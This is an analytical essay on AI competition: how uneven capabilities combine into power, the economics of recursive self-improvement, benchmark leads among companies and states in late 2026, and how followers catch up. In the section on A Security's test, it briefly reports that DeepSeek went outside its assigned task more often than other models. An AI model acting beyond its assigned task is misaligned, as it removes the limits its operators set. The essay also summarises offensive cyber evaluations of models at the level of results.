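*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes an elasticity of 0.3 between the tasks in an economy, based partly on studies of how easily businesses replace workers with machines. One review of those studies favours an average of 0.3, and more recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these figures, since businesses can also replace workers by automating more tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3, the specialist's power in the illustration would be only 1.34.

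Computers are a good test of whether one input can easily replace others, because they have improved far more than anything else. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should have spent a growing share of their budgets on it as it became cheaper. Instead, the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people still have to decide what to compute.

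Jones and Tonetti also estimated that productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used. Most of the benefit came from using machines for more tasks, which suggests that an actor gains more from extending its abilities to new fields than from getting further ahead in one. The estimate is preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to judge which tasks businesses had automated and when.

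This evidence shows that bottlenecks matter, but it doesn't give an elasticity for contests between AI powers, because it concerns the production of ordinary goods over decades. Biology and cyber operations may combine quite differently in a conflict. The elasticity may also change over time. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects, uses a single fixed value of ρ for human and AI labour, but according to its documentation the real relationship is probably much richer and will evolve. For example, an army that lacks skilled pilots cannot replace them next week, but within ten years it might redesign its aircraft to fly without them.

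AI could also remove the weak links themselves. In Jones and Tonetti's main simulation, American growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If automation moves as fast across the whole economy as it has in the computer industry, growth becomes explosive by around 2060. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes other research in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough. Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that weak links largely explain why economists expect much less from AI than people in the industry do. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) traces this disagreement in turn to different beliefs about how general AI will be.

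The debate is relevant to specialised AI because a collection of specialised systems will leave its owner with a bottleneck wherever nobody has built a good system, and the owner may have to buy or steal what is missing. A general system that can learn almost any task may soon remove those bottlenecks.

### Using one lead to gain others

A lead in one field can free people to work on the others. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply. Suppose there are two tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day the worker spends on it. Dividing the day equally gives each task a quality of 0.5, for a total of 0.25. If a machine does the first task only as well as the worker did, the worker can spend the whole day on the second, which doubles the total to 0.5.

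A state that automated its cyber operations could move skilled people into biology, if their skills transferred. However, *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) finds that the benefit of automating one step depends on whether AI can also do the steps next to it, so better AI may bring little benefit until it passes a threshold.

A lead in AI research is even more valuable if it directly improves the actor's other skills. In the two-field illustration, suppose the specialist's best field is AI research, and each period its weak skill grows by a tenth of the level of its strong skill. With ρ at −1, the specialist's power rises from 1.8 to 3.14 after one period and to 4.27 after two, when it overtakes the generalist. If the generalist can use its own research skill of 4 in the same way, it is still ahead after two periods, but after three the specialist leads by 5.24 to 4.52.

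This is the formal case for treating AI research as the critical field. A specialist with a lead in biology or persuasion might never rise above its ceiling of 2, but a lead in AI research can remove that ceiling. The result depends heavily on how quickly research improves the weak skill. If the weak skill grew by a hundredth of the strong one in each period instead of a tenth, the specialist would need 18 periods to overtake even a generalist that did not improve. In that time, the generalist could copy the specialist's methods or try to stop it.

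*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why an AI's research skill may not spread to other fields. It distinguishes the narrow capabilities that AI needs to improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that matter to the wider economy. AI could become far better at improving algorithms, and perhaps at other work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and coding, while other fields lag for lack of data. The AI's owner would then have a large lead in AI research that did little to help it in the lagging fields, at least for a while.

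Progress in AI research has bottlenecks of its own. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation at first, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole about 1.8 times as efficient, and no improvement to that process alone could more than double the overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can also help with the part that is holding it back.

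Researchers can judge whether an acceleration will sustain itself by multiplying the effects around the feedback loop. Suppose a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and each 1% of extra capability speeds up the discovery of further improvements by 0.8%. The loop contributes 0.4% (0.5 × 0.8). If past discoveries directly add another 0.5%, the total is 0.9%. Because this is less than the original 1%, the growth rate falls. If the 0.8% rose to 1.2%, the total would be 1.1% and progress would keep accelerating, even with no more researchers or computing power.

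In their calibration, the acceleration becomes self-sustaining if a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the first coding agents appeared, based on how much engineers say AI helps them. That figure is uncertain and has been rising, so they do not rule out reaching the threshold in the near future.

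Running more copies of an AI researcher may not make up for its limited abilities. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work it does per unit of computing power. A model of AI progress that ignores this distinction implies, implausibly according to the paper, that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. Research also requires computing power for experiments and data for training, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes.

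### When specialists can combine against a generalist

Two opposite specialists may overcome their weaknesses much sooner by joining forces. If actors with strengths of (9, 1) and (1, 9) pool their abilities evenly, they average 5 in each field, so their power is 5 at any elasticity, compared with the generalist's 4. This is an average per member, so it leaves out the added advantage of combining two actors' resources. Including the generalist in an even three-way pool would lower the average to 4.67, so the specialists would have little reason to accept it unless they needed its resources.

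The calculation assumes that the partners combine perfectly. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows that a real combination can fall far short of this. On 952 test questions, a perfect system for choosing between a person's answer and an AI's would have scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the AI alone, but the system tested gained only 0.4 points. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions a person would answer better.

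The two specialists would have to capture just over two-thirds of their possible gain to match the generalist. If they captured only 5%, their power would be less than 2. Combining research or armed forces is different from answering test questions together, but states must also work out whose judgement to trust. Partners with different knowledge have a better chance of capturing the gain. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), combining a person's judgement with an AI's helps over a wider range of AI ability when their information overlaps less.

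The partners also have to agree on how to divide their gains. In Imas and colleagues' model, each coder's pay rises from 1.49 to 4.13 after the writers arrive, and the writers earn the same, because competition between firms sets wages. Two states have no such market to set their shares. Each would fall back to 1.8 if the other left, so either could threaten to leave unless it got a larger share. The generalist could exploit this by offering one of them a separate deal. Each partner might also hesitate to share the software and data that make the partnership work, since the other could copy them and become a generalist itself.

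Countries that share an enemy can overcome these problems for a time. During the Second World War, the United States sent the Soviet Union about 400,000 jeeps and trucks, which helped move and supply the army that did most of the fighting against Germany on land. Within a few years of their victory, the two countries were preparing for war with each other.

### How often the stronger side wins

Even a clear advantage in power doesn't guarantee victory. Economists often represent the odds with a contest function, in which A and B are the two sides' power:

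A's chance of winning = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

The number m measures how reliably the stronger side wins. If the pair of specialists, with a power of 5, faces the generalist, with a power of 4, the pair wins 56% of the time when m is 1 and 90% of the time when m is 10. The 90% figure is about the same as the win rate for a player with the 400-point chess advantage in Kokotajlo's argument. A lone specialist with a power of 1.8 would beat the generalist 31% of the time when m is 1, but only about once in 3,000 contests when m is 10.

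Repeated contests favour the stronger side. If that side has a 56% chance of winning each of 101 independent contests, it has about an 87% chance of winning most of them. A small lead may therefore matter more in a long competition than in a single crisis, provided the weaker side does not catch up.

Real contests differ in both m and the elasticity, and the comparisons below are rough judgements. Both are probably high in software sales. Customers who can switch easily will tend to choose the best product, so a small lead in quality can win most of the market. A company can also pool its profits from different markets, and a very profitable one can buy many of the skills it lacks. This works only while others are willing to sell, and they may not be if the company needs advanced chips.

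Elections probably have a low m, because voters have existing loyalties and unexpected events can matter more than either campaign. The side with the more persuasive AI would improve its chances but could still easily lose.

Conventional war is closer to the low-elasticity case. An army with excellent intelligence still needs ammunition, fuel, working communications, and people or machines to hold the territory it takes. As Weisiger argued, success with drones may depend on how quickly factories can replace them. A lead in military software would be worth much less to a state that could not build the weapons to use it.

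Stealing secrets through a cyberattack is different because the attacker may need only one way in. Its best method can therefore matter more than the average of all its methods, and the specialist's 1 may not matter if its 9 is enough to get in. For the defender, one unprotected machine can undo the work of securing all the others.

No value of m describes a nuclear confrontation well. In the function, one side wins and the other loses, but a state that is losing a war may still be able to destroy its opponent.

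Bottlenecks can also help an attacker. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, because damage to one link can do great harm. His example is someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. An actor whose capabilities are too uneven to build much power of its own might still be able to reduce a rival's power.

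In the two-field illustration with ρ at −1, the specialist could use its lead in cyber operations to cut the generalist's strength in the other field from 4 to 1. The generalist's power would fall from 4 to 1.6, below the specialist's 1.8, even though the specialist had not improved at anything. The specialist would stay ahead only until the generalist repaired the damage. It would also be very vulnerable to retaliation, since an attack that reduced its strength in its weak field from 1 to 0.5 would cut its power to 0.95.

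## Who leads in which fields, and for how long

To apply these comparisons to real companies and states, we need to know who leads each field, by how much, and how long the lead may last. In late 2026 the leading AI companies were close together, and several led in at least one field. States differed much more, particularly in chips, factories and electricity supply.

### Leads among companies

No company led on every test in September 2026. Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work done through a computer's command line, compared with 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, beat Astra by 65.0% to 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, when the models could use tools. OpenAI also reported that Astra led on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, and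 on FrontierMath Erdős, a mathematics test. The Humanity's Last Exam result is the most convincing of these because OpenAI had no reason to flatter a competitor.

Within ten weeks, newer models had overtaken several of these. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI between 9 and 18 November. One of them, Claude Fable 5.2, set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Google did best in user votes on Arena, formerly LMArena, in the last full week of November, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a test from the industry research firm SemiAnalysis. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which has 206 tasks from eleven commercially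 valuable fields, including chip design, biology, law and cybersecurity.

| Field or test | Leader | Size of lead, or qualification | Who reported it | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch Capabilities Index) | Anthropic, Fable 5.2 | 174, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra | Epoch AI | 11 November |
| Answers that users prefer | Google, Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527, against 1,512 for Meta's Muse Wonder | Arena | 23–29 November |
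| Programming of web pages | Anthropic, Fable 5.2 | 1,822, against 1,769 for Gemini 4 Carbon | Arena | 23–29 November |
| Professional work (GDPx) | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Weak at software engineering | SemiAnalysis | 26 November |
| Automation tasks (AutomationBench) | Google, Gemini 4 Carbon | 53.9%, against 51.4% for Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | November |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | Anthropic, Opus 5.5 | 8.5 points over GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic | September |
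| Academic questions with tools | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | 7.8 points over GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September |
| Interactive puzzles and FrontierMath Erdős | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Before the November releases | OpenAI | September |

Most of these leads are too small to matter much strategically. On Arena's scale, Google's 15-point lead over Meta means voters would prefer its answer about 52% of the time, and the margins of error overlap. Fable 5.2 ranked only eighth in the general ranking, one point below Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Nine months of progress had barely changed what voters preferred, though they could tell the two companies' web pages apart more easily.

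The five-point lead on Epoch's index is more substantial. The best score rose by about 11 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, so five points is nearly four months of progress at that pace. But Epoch compared Fable 5.2 with the earlier Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2. On another combined index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 led with 65 points at its highest effort setting. At the next setting down, the leading models were tied at 62, according to *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* by the blogger thezvi. Part of Anthropic's lead therefore came from using more computing power on each question.

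Anthropic's lead in software is the best supported, because it appears in Anthropic's own tests, in Arena's votes and indirectly in SemiAnalysis's finding that Astra is weak at software. It may also be the most valuable, since AI research involves a lot of programming. The lead in mathematics is harder to judge. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Google's models were producing proofs too. If the report is right, OpenAI's September scores are weak evidence of who was ahead by December.

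### How access rules create leads

Public rankings leave out some of the strongest systems for cyber operations and biology because developers sell them only to approved customers. OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers in September. In November it restricted a separate model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing.

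Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 and costs the same, but it has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. According to TecAdmin, organisations must pass one of Anthropic's verification programmes to use it directly, while some business customers can use it through a security product. An approved customer therefore gains an advantage over organisations without access, without building anything, and Anthropic gains influence by deciding who qualifies.

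Approved users can do a lot with early access to a model. Anthropic gave its Project Glasswing partners early access to Mythos Preview so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for July reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests that AI found many of them, though organisations may also have been looking harder.

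Anthropic's head start was short. It announced Mythos Preview, a restricted model, in April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in British government tests, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*, which relies on a report by Ars Technica. In August the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.3 with open weights. Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be chance.

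On this test, restriction gave approved users about four months before anyone could download a model of similar ability. That may be enough time to find a flaw but too little to repair every machine. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome.

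### Leads among states

States are harder to rank than AI models because they compete in manufacturing, military strength and electricity supply as well as software. The table gives a rough ranking for December 2026.

| Field | Leader | Main challengers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest general models | United States | China, about three to nine months behind |
| Open-weight models | China | United States |
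| AI chips | United States in design, Taiwan in manufacturing | China, South Korea |
| Installed AI computing | United States | China |
| Electricity generation | China | United States |
| Industrial robots and manufacturing | China | Japan, United States, South Korea, Germany |
| Biological models | United States and United Kingdom | China |
| Military use | No clear leader | United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel |

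The most careful comparison of general models comes from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated up to then, and put it about eight months behind the best American models. The gap varied enormously between fields:

| Field | Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% |
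| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 46% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% |

CAISI also combined its results into one rating, on which every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solved half the time, DeepSeek would have succeeded about 7% of the time. The two countries would have looked level on the mathematics scores alone.

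Other estimates vary widely. DeepSeek estimated in its technical paper that V4 was three to six months behind the leading models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the best Chinese models trailed by only 3% in October, according to the Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). That figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on LiveBench, a public benchmark, and models with similar scores can still differ greatly on difficult work. Only three of the top fifteen models on LiveBench were Chinese.

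By late November the gap looked larger. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Artificial Analysis scores of 65 for Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, and suggests the lag could grow to nine months. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, which slightly lowered the Chinese models' position.

CAISI's estimate deserves the most weight, even though its government has a stake in the answer. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of them used problems that developers could not have trained on. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, V4 appeared to be only two months behind.

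China has a clear lead in open-weight models. In Epoch AI's data from June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 152.7, while OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, by then ten months old, scored about 141. This lead gives China less power than an equal lead in closed models would, because Americans can download the models too. thezvi notes with surprise in *AI #190* that a new Microsoft model builds on one of Alibaba's. The lead also depends on Chinese companies continuing to release the weights of their best models, but Alibaba withheld those of its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max.

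The United States has its largest lead in computing. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. China is also more exposed to disruptions in the chip supply chain, according to Epoch research that Stewart (2026) summarises in *The Epoch Brief* for October. Trade data suggests that smugglers have moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, which is small compared with what American data-centre companies spend.

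China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that this gives China much of an advantage in AI. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and extra power cannot make up for missing chips. Cheap electricity does help China run its own, less efficient chips. The extra power would matter much more if Chinese factories could make enough advanced chips, or if American companies had chips they could not connect to the grid.

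China has by far the most industrial robots at work. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024, of which Chinese factories installed about 295,000 and American factories about 34,000. Most industrial robots repeat fixed movements, so these figures measure manufacturing strength more than AI. Models that let a robot respond to unfamiliar objects are a separate field. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, which would mean 400 failures a day on a line that handles 10,000 parts. The trial did not compare the model with Chinese ones, so it does not show which country leads.

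Many of the best-known biological models came from Britain and the United States. Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold mainly in London, and the Arc Institute in California published Evo 2, which learned from the DNA of more than 100,000 species and strains. Because developers publish many of these models, a country's lead in building them gives it only a limited advantage in using them. General models are also spreading through biology. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using language models almost as often as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, though they use language models for reading, writing and programming as well as other research tasks.

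Armed forces keep their best systems secret, so any ranking of military AI is partly guesswork. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These show that it has access to leading models, but are little evidence of how well its forces use them. Russia and Ukraine have more recent experience of fighting a large war with drones, most of which people still steer. That experience may be more useful in a similar war than a better general model, but much less useful in a conflict at sea.

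### Building AI and using it

A country can benefit greatly from AI without leading in its development. Denmark has no frontier model, but Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reported that 42% of Danish firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, about twice the EU average. Mercedes-Benz can gain from a robot model that Google built. These users become more productive, but they depend on the supplier unless the model has open weights.

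A good user can also beat an owner of stronger models at a particular job. The Israeli company A Security built a four-agent system to find flaws in web applications and tested seven models in it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in each run, the highest rate in the test. It cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, against $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models.

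The result does not show that China leads in cyber operations. A Security tested models from Google, xAI and OpenAI but none from Anthropic, and its cost figures left out several parts of a full scan. DeepSeek also went outside its assigned task more often than the others. Even so, a company that needs thousands of routine checks may get more from a cheap model in a well-designed system than from the most capable model.

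Qian argues that American debate often confuses these kinds of lead. People cite China's electricity, engineers or use of AI as evidence that it is about to overtake the United States in frontier models, although none of these has removed its shortage of advanced chips. The opposite mistake is to treat having the best model as proof of national strength. As Horowitz warned, an army or economy gains little from a model its people are slow to use.

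### How long leads in models last

From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models in turn took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that their median time in first place was about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for 352 days before that, but none of the later models led for 100 days. Kokotajlo estimates that a seven-week lead would be decisive only if progress were more than 200 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

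Companies stay ahead for longer than their individual models do. OpenAI led for 194 days in a row, first with o1-mini for 96 days and then with o1 for 98. Many leads were too small to mean much. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0, with an uncertainty of more than ten points in each score. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, so some leads would last longer if it required a clear difference.

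New models appear so often that a ranking can be out of date before anyone has tested all the models in it. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, or about one a week.

The United States has kept its lead far longer than any single company has. If Chinese developers progress at the same speed as American ones, they will stay about eight months behind, no matter how often the leading American company changes.

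Open-weight models also trail the best closed models by a fairly steady interval. Between January and May 2026 the lag averaged four months, up from three in Epoch AI's previous estimate. Epoch AI counts an open model as caught up when its score is no longer clearly worse than the older closed model's. If the open model must score higher, the lag grows to six months. The true lag may be longer still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies do not always release their strongest closed models.

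In cyber operations, the AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models lagged behind closed models by four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. The Decoder reports that open models are also much cheaper to run and that nobody can control who uses them, so the narrower gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

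Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, using a somewhat different measure, a version of Epoch's index that covers only cyber tests. The two ranges overlap, so they do not show whether the gap has started to widen again.

The gap can be much wider on a single cyber test. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it well below the latest leading models. One part of the assessment measured how far each model could get in exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome. The leading American models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

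Leads in hardware generally last longer, because a country needs many years to build its own advanced chip industry.

### How followers catch up

The simplest way to catch up with a leader is to read what it publishes. Google DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in a scientific paper in May 2024 but at first kept the program private. By November, researchers at MIT had released Boltz-1, an open model they reported was about as accurate. ByteDance also published its own version, Protenix. The paper's detailed description, together with public data, allowed other skilled teams to follow within months. The leading language-model companies now publish much less about how they train their models.

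People who change jobs take knowledge with them. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, both returned to China from the United States. But such moves are less common than these prominent cases suggest. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to research cited by Qian. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have less computing power for experiments. Staff probably carry more knowledge between American companies than between the United States and China.

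Distillation, in which a follower trains its model on a leader's answers, can be cheap. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost $400,000 at Fable 5.2's ordinary price, far less than a frontier training run. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese laboratories are widely believed to have relied on distillation, though several deny it.

A follower that uses distillation may become stronger in some fields than in others. The headline of The Decoder's report on Kimi K3 suggests that distillation may explain why the model trails so far in cyber operations. One plausible reason is that American companies block many cyber requests, so a follower can collect many answers about mathematics but few about how to exploit a serious flaw. The leader would then keep its advantage longest in the fields where it shares least. Companies have also begun to hide the reasoning behind their models' answers,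 which leaves less for a follower to copy.

A thief could skip training by stealing a model's parameters, but would still need enough chips to run the model for many users. There is little public evidence of such theft. thezvi reports that OpenAI caught an employee planting a physical bug in October, which suggests attempted spying but does not show that anyone obtained a model.

### What could make leads last longer

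The most obvious way to extend a lead is to add computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that the world's new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. The United States has received about seven times as much new capacity as China since 2022, and sevenfold growth takes a little over two years at that rate. By this rough measure, China is about two years behind in chips, but its models are only about eight months behind. Chinese developers have presumably compensated by using efficient methods, renting foreign computers and doing some distillation.

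Renting computing power has recently become harder for Chinese AI companies. Zhipu delayed some releases after the US Commerce Department tightened its rules for data centres that serve Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, which would make it less vulnerable to such rules but may slow it down during the move.

Private data could preserve leads in particular fields. Most developers begin by training on much the same public text, then improve their models through post-training, which uses practice problems, feedback and records of people doing real tasks. A rival cannot gather this material from the web, although Chinese companies can buy some of it from specialist suppliers. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training rose from about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to a projected 55% in late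 2026. In robotics, China's factories could eventually give its developers records of physical work that American companies lack.

A company can also protect its lead by keeping a model to itself, because rivals cannot distil a model without querying it. The company then gives up revenue and the chance to learn from customers, and outsiders may not know that the lead exists. In December 2026, US security agencies and eight large technology companies called for a rapid move to new forms of encryption after unexpected advances in cryptography. In *AI #197*, thezvi connects these advances with AI and warns that such abilities could be terrifying if American closed models did not have a large lead, though the details were still unclear.

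Automated research might widen the gap between leaders and followers. After DeepSeek V4's release, CFR suggested that this could already be happening, because American companies were using AI to build their next models. As with Kokotajlo's two cars, a follower eight months behind that gets the same boost eight months later falls further behind in progress but stays eight months behind in time. Fable 5.2 scored higher than the earlier trend predicted, which fits this account, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is only one data point.

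Leaders may also choose to give up part of their advantage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies can slow AI development for safety only by as much as their lead over China allows. If American developers were eight months ahead and worked at half speed for a year while Chinese developers kept their pace, the lead would shrink to two months. Amodei therefore wants to make the lead as large as possible first. Qian asked people in Washington how large it would have to be before they felt comfortable slowing down, and none had a clear answer.
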